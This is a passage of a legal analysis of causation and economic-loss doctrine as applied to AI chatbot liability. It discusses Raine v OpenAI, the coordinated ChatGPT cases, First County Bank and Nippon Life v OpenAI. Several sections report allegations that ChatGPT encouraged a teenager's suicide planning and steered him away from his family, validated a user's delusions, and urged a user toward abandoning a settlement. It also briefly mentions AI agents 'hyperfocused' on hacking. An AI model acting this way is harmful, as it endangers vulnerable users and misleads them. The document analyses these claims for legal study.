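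In an AI case, a court must work out what a carefully built system would have produced and then what the person would have done in response. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about chest pain, the chatbot tells him to rest, and he suffers a serious heart attack at home. An expert puts the same question to a properly tested version 1,000 times, and 800 of the answers are to go to hospital. Other evidence suggests a 60% chance that he would have gone in time if the chatbot had told him to.

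0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Each step is more likely than not, but the two together are not. A judge who decides the steps one at a time would find for him, while a judge who considers them together would find against him. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and English judges tend to treat each fact as certain once the claimant has proved it on the balance of probabilities, which helps a claimant whose two steps are each only moderately strong.

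English law awards no damages for a reduced chance of recovery if that chance was already below one half. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. The same rule would apply if an AI system missed a patient's cancer. Some American states, including Massachusetts, compensate patients for the lost chance itself in medical cases.

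### Substitutes for direct proof

Rerunning the logged prompts is the most direct way to find out what a better system would have done. The expert needs the model version the claimant used, its hidden instructions, any stored memory of the user and the randomness settings, all of which the provider usually holds. The method works well for a single question or scan but much less well for a long conversation. Once the safer version gives a different reply, the user's real next message no longer fits, and the expert has to guess what the user would have typed.

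If the provider kept no logs, the claimant may ask the court to infer what they would have shown. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not measured noise levels on its ships, despite its duty to do so. The Court of Appeal held that judges in such cases should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. American federal courts are stricter about lost electronic records. Their procedural rules let a judge tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party should have been preserving them for litigation and meant to deprive its opponent of them. A provider that never logged conversations may escape that sanction.

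A claimant may also rely on material contribution, which the House of Lords accepted in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker had inhaled silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The employer was liable because the dust from that source had contributed materially to his disease. The UKJT sees no reason why the principle could not apply to AI, and Mishcon de Reya explains that no single party's breach has to have been necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. An obvious example would be a patient hurt by a poorly trained model, a careless application built on it and a hospital that ignored error reports.

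The principle does not help a claimant who cannot show that the AI contributed at all. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but several conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was responsible. *Fairchild* accepts proof of a materially increased risk, but in *Barker v Corus* (2006) Lord Hoffmann confined it to cases where the competing causes operate in the same way, as asbestos from two employers does. A chatbot's messages and a bereavement do not operate in the same way, so *Fairchild* would probably not help a family trying to prove which of them led to a death.

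California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it must be more than remote or trivial. This wording is more favorable to plaintiffs than the but-for test, though jurors are ordinarily told that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

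Proximate cause limits liability even when factual cause is clear. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's charterers carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that they were not liable for the fire. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of harm.

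*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) limits how far defendants can take this. Post Office workers left a manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him severely. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

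*Hughes* supports the scholars who think that an AI provider need only foresee the general kind of failure. If a medical chatbot might foreseeably injure someone by giving bad advice, it should not matter that the particular advice was bizarre.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts reaches similar results with a different test. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child may shoot somebody. If the child instead breaks her toe by dropping the gun on it, the adult is not liable, because any heavy object would have done the same. Likewise, a developer that skips testing its tumour-detection software is responsible for missed tumours, but that failure would not make it responsible if the software overheated a computer and started a fire.

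### When somebody else's act intervenes

Section 34 of the Restatement applies the same limit where an independent act also helped to cause the harm. An intervening act does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that act was one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless. In *Derdiarian v Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had put only a flimsy barrier around a roadworks site in New York. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed through the barrier and hit a worker. New York's highest court upheld the finding of liability because a proper barrier is meant to stop vehicles that leave the road for any reason.

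Two Californian cases show how much depends on what the defendant did to bring about the other person's choice. In *Weirum v RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the risk that excited young listeners would drive recklessly was what made the contest careless. In *Modisette v Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime on a motorway hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have designed the phone to block FaceTime while its user was driving. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of their claim, holding that Apple owed no duty and that the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote.

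*Weirum* helps a plaintiff who can show that a chatbot's messages urged the user on, while *Modisette* helps a provider whose system was merely the tool the user happened to have. Which case a chatbot conversation more closely resembles will often depend on the transcript.

English courts give more weight to whether the claimant's own decision was reasonable. In *McKew v Holland & Hannen & Cubitts* (1969), a man whose leg sometimes gave way after an accident at work started down a steep staircase that had no handrail, without anyone's help, and fell. The House of Lords held that his unreasonable decision broke the chain. In *Wieland v Cyril Lord Carpets* (1969), a woman fell on some stairs because a neck collar she wore because of an earlier injury stopped her from using her bifocals properly. The court held the original defendant liable for the fall too, because she had acted reasonably.

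These rules favour people who followed medical advice because they believed it. In the suits Law360 describes over the pastor's delayed care and the epilepsy patient's death, the user's decision to follow ChatGPT's advice is the expected result of giving it. If the advice was careless, it was careless because someone might act on it. OpenAI would probably do better to argue that the warnings were adequate or that the user would have done the same without ChatGPT. A user's unreasonable trust in the answer may reduce the damages without ending the claim.

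### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free decision that ended everyone else's responsibility. In *Scheffer v Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death and that the railway was not liable.

Most American states still start from this rule but make exceptions. A defendant may be liable if the wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to understand or control the act. Hospitals, jails and others with custody of someone they know to be at risk may also be liable. In *Tate v Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal added that a defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress may be liable for a resulting suicide even if the person knew what he was doing.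 For negligence, the court still required an uncontrollable impulse.

California's courts have also been reluctant to hold people liable for the suicide of someone they advised or influenced but did not have in custody. In *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. In *McCollum v CBS*, also from 1988, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court relied partly on free speech, but also found that his suicide was not a reasonably foreseeable consequence of releasing the music. OpenAI could cite both cases. The obvious reply is that a chatbot, unlike a record, composes its messages for one person, who may already have disclosed that he is suicidal.

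English law has moved further from the old rule. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that the police could not use his suicide as a defence, even though he was of sound mind, because they had a duty to guard against it. It halved the damages for his share of responsibility. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine accident and killed himself almost six years later. His employer was liable to his widow. Under these cases, an English claimant who proved that a chatbot's carelessly designed messages caused a depressive illness would have a good answer to the argument that suicide broke the chain, but proving the illness and its cause would be harder.

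### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant and helped him plan his death. They call this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". These allegations have not been proved at trial.

Their account of factual cause depends on changes that OpenAI allegedly made to its rules for the model. They say that OpenAI originally programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, told it in May 2024 to keep such conversations going, and removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content in February 2025. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The earlier rule gives the family an unusually concrete alternative to compare with what happened. But the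 timing alone proves little, since a teenager with worsening depression might have used the chatbot more anyway.

The Raines also plead that proper warnings would have let them monitor or stop Adam's use. This argument depends less on what Adam would have decided. If the jury believes their allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, it could find that his parents would otherwise have learned of the danger and got him help.

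OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its statement in court that he had described significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used the chatbot. His being more vulnerable than other teenagers is no defence, because a defendant must take its victim as it finds him. But if a jury found that he would have died when he did without ChatGPT, his parents would not have proved factual cause.

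General evidence about chatbots and suicide will not settle that. OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and in a population that large, some people will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. The best evidence is probably the record of Adam's own conversations. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

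The company's other defence is that Adam's own conduct caused his death. In its formal answer, quoted by Futurism, it blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", and it says he broke its terms of service. Under California law, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. Banning a use in the terms of service makes it unauthorised, but also suggests that the company had thought of it.

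The family's allegations strongly support foreseeability. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own moderation tool flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They also allege that the company already cut off requests that infringed copyright. OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times could support either side, because it suggests both that he had chances to seek help and did not take them and that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

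Under section 34, the Raines should win the argument about intervening acts if they can prove that weakening the self-harm safeguards was careless, because suicide is the risk those safeguards exist to reduce. OpenAI can still argue from the older Californian decisions that negligence is not enough without an uncontrollable impulse, and no appeal court has yet applied those decisions to a chatbot. Factual cause looks harder for the family to prove.

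### The coordinated cases and First County Bank

*Raine* is one of the twelve cases that the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy issued the *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) over the objections of the Raine family and First County Bank. He also paused all the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a judge was assigned to manage them. Judge Ethan Schulman was assigned, and in August he approved the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

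The proceeding has grown since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more individual suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October and expected to join it. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, also describes the litigation as unresolved. No verdict has been reported in any of the cases.

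Eight states sued OpenAI on the same October day, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety. State consumer-protection laws commonly allow penalties for misleading the public without proof that the deception injured a particular person. Those suits may therefore reach judgment without resolving the causal questions the families face.

In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT accepted and elaborated his delusions about conspiracies against him. A court would once readily have treated his violent act as breaking the chain of causation. But if the messages deepened a psychosis in which he believed that his mother was trying to kill him, his act looks less like an independent choice than that of a user who allegedly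 planned an attack and kept his purpose to himself.

Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked for that case to be paused or dismissed in favour of the bank's, and Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's suicide. The company might also have known of one risk and not the other. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. But Seeborg's distinction matches section 29, under which a jury would have to identify the risk that made OpenAI's conduct careless before deciding which of the two deaths fell within it.

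### What the social-media cases add

Courts have already considered similar arguments about social media. School districts across the United States sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube for the cost of dealing with students' mental-health problems, which they blame on addictive design. The companies replied that too many other people's decisions came between their apps and the schools' costs. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, allowed much of the negligence case to proceed at the pleading stage. She excluded theories that depended on third-party conduct the companies could not have foreseen, along with claims barred by free-speech law or by Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In June 2024, a Los Angeles judge had ruled for the companies on similar claims.

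By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider should not be liable for every act that follows a conversation, but it cannot escape liability merely because a person acted in between. The provider also has less opportunity to blame third parties than a social network does, because its own system generates the messages.

A Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in the related personal-injury cases on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman identified as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Meta argued that her mental-health problems came from a difficult family life. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing and running their platforms and in failing to warn of the dangers, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation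 and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The verdict does not bind other courts, and another jury could see similar evidence differently. It shows that a Californian jury can find a product's design to be a substantial factor in psychological harm even when the plaintiff's life offers other explanations, which is the central dispute in *Raine*. But K.G.M. was alive to describe what the apps had done to her, and her case did not raise the traditional rule about suicide.

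### Professionals who do not check

When a deployer's radiologist or solicitor accepts a false output without checking it, the application developer will argue that the professional's failure was the real cause of the harm. In American law, section 452 of the older Restatement (Second) covers a similar situation. A third person's failure to prevent harm does not normally excuse the defendant who created the danger, unless the whole responsibility for preventing the harm has shifted to the third person. A provider would have to fall within that exception to be excused.

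The best analogy for AI providers is the learned-intermediary rule. A company that makes a prescription drug generally fulfils its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the doctor ignores them, the patient's claim is against the doctor. A developer that sells scan-reading software only to hospitals could argue that it fulfils its own duty by telling radiologists about the software's limits.

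The analogy protects developers less than they may expect. The rule concerns warnings, so it would not excuse careless training or testing of the software. The warning must also be one a professional can use. A radiologist can do little with "Outputs may contain errors", but if she is warned that the software often misses small tumours on images from older scanners, she knows which scans to read again. The rule would not apply when a member of the public asks a chatbot for medical advice, because there is no professional in between.

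Courts disagree about what the patient must prove when the warning was inadequate. In *Himes v Somatics* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a patient can succeed even if a stronger warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation, provided she shows that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position would have refused the treatment. The Supreme Court of Canada had gone further in the breast-implant case, *Hollis v Dow Corning*. The patient did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a proper warning, because a manufacturer that had failed to give one could not argue that the surgeon would have been careless. Under that approach, an AI developer that hid a known weakness could not defend itself by saying that the radiologist never read its notices.

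English courts have been slow to let a professional's mistake excuse an earlier wrongdoer. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee injured at work lost her leg after negligent medical advice. The Court of Appeal held that only grossly negligent treatment would have broken the chain, and divided responsibility 25% to the employer and 75% to the hospital. By analogy, an English judge would probably divide liability between a careless developer and a careless radiologist. The patient may not need to claim against the developer, because the UKJT's view, as reported by Mishcon de Reya, is that a hospital with a non-delegable duty to treat patients safely is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI even if it used the AI carefully.

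The danger of relying on AI is now well known among lawyers. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London warned that lawyers who put fictitious citations before a court could face sanctions as serious as contempt proceedings. Both decisions make lawyers responsible for checking, but neither court decided whether a client could also sue the AI provider, which was not a party to either case.

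The publicity makes it more careless for a lawyer not to check, but also makes it easier for the provider to foresee that some lawyers won't. Foreseeability alone is therefore unlikely to decide the question. A court would probably look at how the provider presented the tool. If it sold a general chatbot with clear warnings, there is a good case that responsibility had passed to the lawyer. If it advertised a legal research product as reliable enough to save lawyers the trouble of checking, it encouraged them not to check. The client of a lawyer who trusted such a product would still face another obstacle, because the client's loss is usually financial.

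## Why is losing money treated differently from being injured?

A shop that misses a day's orders because its chatbot failed loses only money, as does a client whose lawyer trusted an invented citation. English and American courts usually reject negligence claims for pure economic loss, even when the defendant was careless and could easily have foreseen the loss. American lawyers call this the economic loss rule. If the parties have a contract, it determines who bears the loss, while a defendant who is a stranger to the claimant usually owes no duty of care to protect the claimant's income.

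### When the parties have a contract

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Delaval had made the turbines for four supertankers. Turbine parts deteriorated on three of the ships, and on the fourth someone had fitted a valve backwards. The companies chartering the ships sued Delaval in tort for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. The court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to stop a product from damaging itself.

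Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a turbine that breaks down is a disappointing purchase, and that buyers can protect themselves against disappointing purchases by contract. They can pay more for a generous warranty, or pay less and accept the risk. If tort law covered the repairs anyway, contract law would "drown in a sea of tort". The court held the charterers to their agreement to take the ships as they were and pay for repairs.

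*East River* is a maritime decision, so it does not bind state courts, but most states follow a similar rule. A business whose AI subscription produces unusable reports, or stops working for a day, is in much the same position as the charterers. It can sue the provider for breach of contract. If the contract caps the provider's liability at a few months' fees, the business usually cannot recover more by suing for negligence.

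English law is less strict in form, because a claimant with a contract may sometimes sue in tort as well, but the result is often the same. In *Robinson v P E Jones* (2011), a man discovered defective flues in his house more than a decade after he bought it, too late to sue the builder in contract. The Court of Appeal held that the builder had not assumed responsibility in tort for the cost of repairing them.

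Blackmun assumed that commercial parties have roughly equal bargaining power. That is doubtful when a small firm accepts a model provider's standard terms online and may only be able to choose between providers with similar terms.

### When the parties are strangers

In *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm that had hired the ship lost the use of the ship for about two weeks. The US Supreme Court rejected the firm's claim because the dock had wronged the ship's owner, and the firm's contract with the owner did not by itself entitle the firm to recover.

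The clearest English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973). Workmen digging up a road cut the electricity cable to a steel factory, leaving it without power for more than fourteen hours. The factory had to remove the metal in its furnace before it solidified. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the damage to that metal and £400 for the lost profit on it. By two to one, it refused a further £1,767 for the lost profit on four batches the factory could not melt during the power cut. The metal for those batches was undamaged, so the lost profit on them was pure economic loss.

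The House of Lords applied the same reasoning to defective buildings in *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991). A council had carelessly approved the design of a house's foundations, which later cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than it would have been worth in sound condition. The council was not liable, because a defect that damages only the house itself just makes the house worth less than its buyer paid.

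The largest recent test was the Supreme Court of California's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaped from an underground storage facility near Los Angeles for four months, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses, including a taekwondo school, a family day care and a firm arranging home loans, sued over lost customers. The court assumed that their allegations were true and unanimously held that the gas company owed them no duty to protect their income. It found that American courts almost all agreed, with New Jersey as the exception. In *People Express v Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court had let an airline sue over a railway fire that closed its terminal for twelve hours, because the airline belonged to an identifiable class whose losses were particularly foreseeable.

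In *1688782 Ontario Inc v Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court held by five to four that a meat supplier owed sandwich shops no duty of care for lost profits. Maple Leaf had recalled its meat after a listeria outbreak, leaving Mr. Sub shops short of it for weeks. The shops had no contract with Maple Leaf, but their franchise terms required them to buy its meat. The majority reasoned that Maple Leaf's promise to supply safe food was meant to protect the people who ate it, and that the shops could have sought protection in their own contracts.

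A business that depends on an application built on one foundation model is in a similar position to the sandwich shops, because the application developer chose the model and the business may have had no say. The majority would answer that the business should have negotiated with the application developer.

### One failure and four losses

Suppose a kidney dialysis clinic uses an AI tool to control the chemicals in its treatment fluid. A fault in the tool's foundation model causes it to mix the fluid wrongly, and the fluid makes a patient seriously ill and corrodes the clinic's machines. The developer corrects the fault within an hour, but repairs close the clinic for seven days. The clinic's filter supplier sells less that week.

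The table assumes that the foundation model developer was careless, that its carelessness caused all four losses, and that it has no contract with any of the claimants. The figures are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's medical costs, suffering and lost wages | $90,000 | Yes, because all of it follows from bodily injury |
| Repairs to the clinic's machines | $60,000 | Yes, because the fault damaged the clinic's property |
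| Clinic's income for seven days | $70,000 | Yes, because the clinic closed to repair that property |
| Supplier's lost sales | $15,000 | No, because the fault damaged nothing of the supplier's |

The supplier loses its negligence claim even though anyone could foresee that a closed clinic buys no filters. It would have to rely on its contract with the clinic, such as a minimum-order clause.

The clinic's claim for lost income depends on the physical harm. If the fault had switched the tool off for a week without harming anyone or anything, the clinic would have lost the same $70,000 and recovered none of it. If the fault had corroded half the machines and left the rest idle, a court would probably award only the income lost from the corroded machines, following *Spartan Steel*.

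The clinic's contract with the application developer that sold it the tool could also limit a claim against that developer. Most American states would allow a tort claim, subject to any valid limit in the contract, for damage to the machines because they are separate from the tool, but some would not. In *Neibarger v Universal Cooperatives* (1992), the Michigan Supreme Court limited dairy farmers to claims under sales law after faulty milking equipment harmed their cows, because commercial buyers could have foreseen that kind of damage when they bought the equipment.

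### Does the fear of unlimited liability fit AI?

Courts mainly worry about indeterminate liability, a phrase that goes back to Benjamin Cardozo's judgment in *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a case about auditors. Physical harm is usually limited, since an explosion injures only the people near it, but financial loss passes from a business to its suppliers, their staff and the shops where the staff spend their wages. Blackmun called foreseeability "an inadequate brake" on claims for financial loss. In the gas leak case, the plaintiffs proposed compensating every business within five miles, and the California judges saw no good reason to pay one 4.9 miles away and refuse another at 5.1 miles.

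A widely used model could expose its provider to very large claims. If it failed for a day and two million businesses each lost $400, their losses would total $800 million, while each business pays $40 a month for access.

2,000,000 × 400 dollars = 800 million dollars lost

2,000,000 × 40 / 30 = about 2.7 million dollars of revenue that day

The provider would owe about 300 times what it earned that day, not counting the losses of those businesses' customers. Few companies could offer a cheap service with that much liability.

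But a very large liability can still be determinate. A provider has a list of its paying customers and can often estimate how heavily each relies on the model. Those customers have contracts, so the rule for contracting parties already covers them. Most strangers are further removed, such as the filter supplier or the patients of a clinic that had to cancel appointments. The argument about indeterminate liability is strongest for them, because the provider has no list of them. The Supreme Court of California expressly took no view on whether the line-drawing problems it described exist in cyberspace.

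Insurance is another reason for the rule. A business knows its own income and can insure it, while a defendant can hardly insure everyone else's. This reason is weaker when one model serves a whole economy, because a single failure could hit an insurer's policyholders all on the same day, and insurers may respond by charging more or excluding the risk. Lord Denning, in *Spartan Steel*, expected people to put up with power cuts or install a standby generator. A business can similarly keep a second AI tool in reserve, though both tools may run on the same foundation model without the business knowing.

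The California judges also worried that a gas company that had to pay for every sale lost in an evacuation would have a reason to keep the evacuation small and to tell officials less about the danger. This may be the best argument for applying the rule to AI. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault should switch the system off at once, and it would be slower to do so if it owed every customer a day's income.

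Critics answer that the rule leaves people who did nothing wrong to bear large, foreseeable losses. The trial judge in the gas leak case had let the claims proceed, reasoning that companies that do not face the full cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions". In the earlier appeal, *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* (2017), a judge writing separately thought that the day care might deserve different treatment because it depended on local families, and that the majority had used "a meat axe" where it needed a scalpel. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court caps gas company's liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019) notes that even the judges who upheld the rule called it only the "least-worst" option.

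The critics' point about incentives is stronger for AI than it was for the gas leak. The gas company could still be liable to residents whom the leak made ill, so it had good reason to maintain its wells. Bad business forecasts from a model cause no physical injuries, so unless customers negotiate real remedies, the provider's main reason to take care is the risk of losing their business. But the sum of private losses can overstate the harm to society. The legal scholar William Bishop argued in 1982 that one firm's lost sale is often another's gain, and a customer who cannot order from one shop will often buy from another.

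### Lost data, lost accounts and software that breaks itself

The rule depends on whether something other than the product was damaged. *East River* treated each turbine as a single unit, because otherwise nearly every breakdown would count as one part damaging another. By analogy, an application that stops working because its built-in model fails would have damaged only itself. In *Saratoga Fishing v Martinac* (1997), however, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a claim for a skiff, nets and spare parts that a fishing boat's first owner had added before the boat caught fire and sank. Records that a clinic adds to a software system after buying it seem similar to that added equipment, so they may also count as separate property.

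American judges have disagreed about whether data is property that a defendant can damage, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000) that computers that lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. A federal appeals court held in *America Online v St Paul Mercury* (2003) that lost data and software are not tangible property. A claimant has a stronger case if the AI system wiped a disk the claimant owned. In the English criminal case *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal accepted that altering the magnetic particles on a disk could damage the disk.

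Most businesses now keep their files on somebody else's servers, which makes their claim for lost or corrupted files much weaker. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property in England even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal right, but judges still have to decide which digital things qualify. An ordinary file is unlikely to qualify because any number of people can hold copies of it. The new EU directive avoids this problem for consumers by covering destroyed or corrupted data that is not used for professional purposes.

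An account is even harder to treat as property, since it is usually a contractual right to use a service. If a marketplace's AI system wrongly closes a seller's account, the seller must rely on its contract with the marketplace. The seller has no contract with the company that made the system, and the seller's lost income is pure economic loss.

### Exceptions

Courts allow negligence claims for pure economic loss in several situations:

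- The defendant carelessly gave false information and the claimant reasonably relied on it. English courts trace this form of liability, negligent misrepresentation, to *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964).
- The defendant undertook to protect or advise the claimant, and the undertaking extended to the claimant's financial interests.
- The parties had a special relationship. In California this means that the defendant carelessly carried out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. In *J'Aire v Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor whom its landlord had hired to renovate the premises and who finished late.
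- The defendant owed a duty that existed independently of any contract. In *Dittman v UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 people who worked or had worked for a Pennsylvania hospital group. The state's Supreme Court held, at the pleading stage, that the employer had a duty to protect the data and that the economic loss rule did not bar the claim. A Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue part of its suit against the security company CrowdStrike on similar reasoning.

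By analogy with *J'Aire*, if a hospital group hires a developer to build a booking system for one clinic, the developer might owe that clinic a duty. But a foundation model developer offers the same service to everyone and rarely has a particular stranger's interests in mind.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March, an American insurer sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court to recover money without relying on negligence (Nippon Life, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer stopped paying her benefits in 2021, she sued, and in January 2024 she settled and gave up all claims over the policy. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he said she could not.

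According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says she then filed 21 more motions. In February 2025 a judge refused to reopen the case, finding that she had merely had second thoughts. The next month she added the insurer to a second lawsuit, where it says she has filed dozens more papers. One cited a decision that the insurer says no court ever made.

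The insurer puts its legal costs and other expenses at about $300,000. It also wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Nothing it owned suffered physical damage, and it was a stranger to the conversations between Dela Torre and ChatGPT. It makes three claims against OpenAI:

- interfering with the settlement contract by inducing Dela Torre to break it
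- helping her to abuse the court process
- practising law without a licence.

The complaint gives no reason for omitting a negligence claim, but the reason is probably Illinois law. In *In re Chicago Flood Litigation* (1997), the state's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost only income when a tunnel breach flooded the city centre. The insurer fits none of the usual exceptions, because it did not rely on ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI had not undertaken to do anything for it. Comparing ChatGPT to a careless lawyer would not help the insurer either. Under *Pelham v Griesheimer* (1982), an Illinois lawyer owes a duty to someone other than the client only if the client hired the lawyer mainly to benefit that person, and nobody hires a lawyer to benefit an opponent. A claim of ordinary negligence would also not support punitive damages, which require worse conduct.

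Courts are more willing to protect a stranger's money from deliberate wrongs than from careless ones, because the defendant's knowledge and purpose limit who can sue. Someone who knowingly persuades a person to break a contract has chosen the victim. The insurer therefore avoids the economic loss rule but must prove that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intended Dela Torre to break it.

OpenAI moved to dismiss the lawsuit on 15 May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" (quoted in Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court above the Chicago court, reminded people without lawyers that they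 are responsible for the accuracy of what they file (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*).

According to Kalish, the insurer replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, which it infers from how the company trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. The insurer also cites OpenAI's description of AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal. The motion was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling has been reported since.

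The interference claim looks weak on the facts the insurer alleges. Automated monitoring of millions of chats doesn't mean OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement. By the complaint's dates, Dela Torre had also told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she began using ChatGPT for legal help. The insurer can answer that encouraging her still counts as inducement, and that she could never have filed so many papers without the chatbot.

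In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, proposes judging ChatGPT's design instead of its individual answers. He thinks liability for each answer would be "infinite in scope, and practically uninsurable", and would ask whether OpenAI left out controls that a reasonable alternative design would have included. This would give judges a more manageable test of fault, but the insurer's loss would still be purely economic. The court in *East River* rejected claims for such losses in both negligence and strict product liability, and Illinois also applies its economic loss rule to both. An insurer that has lost only legal fees would still have to explain why a product liability claim should cover them.

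## When is a wrong answer from an AI a negligent misrepresentation?

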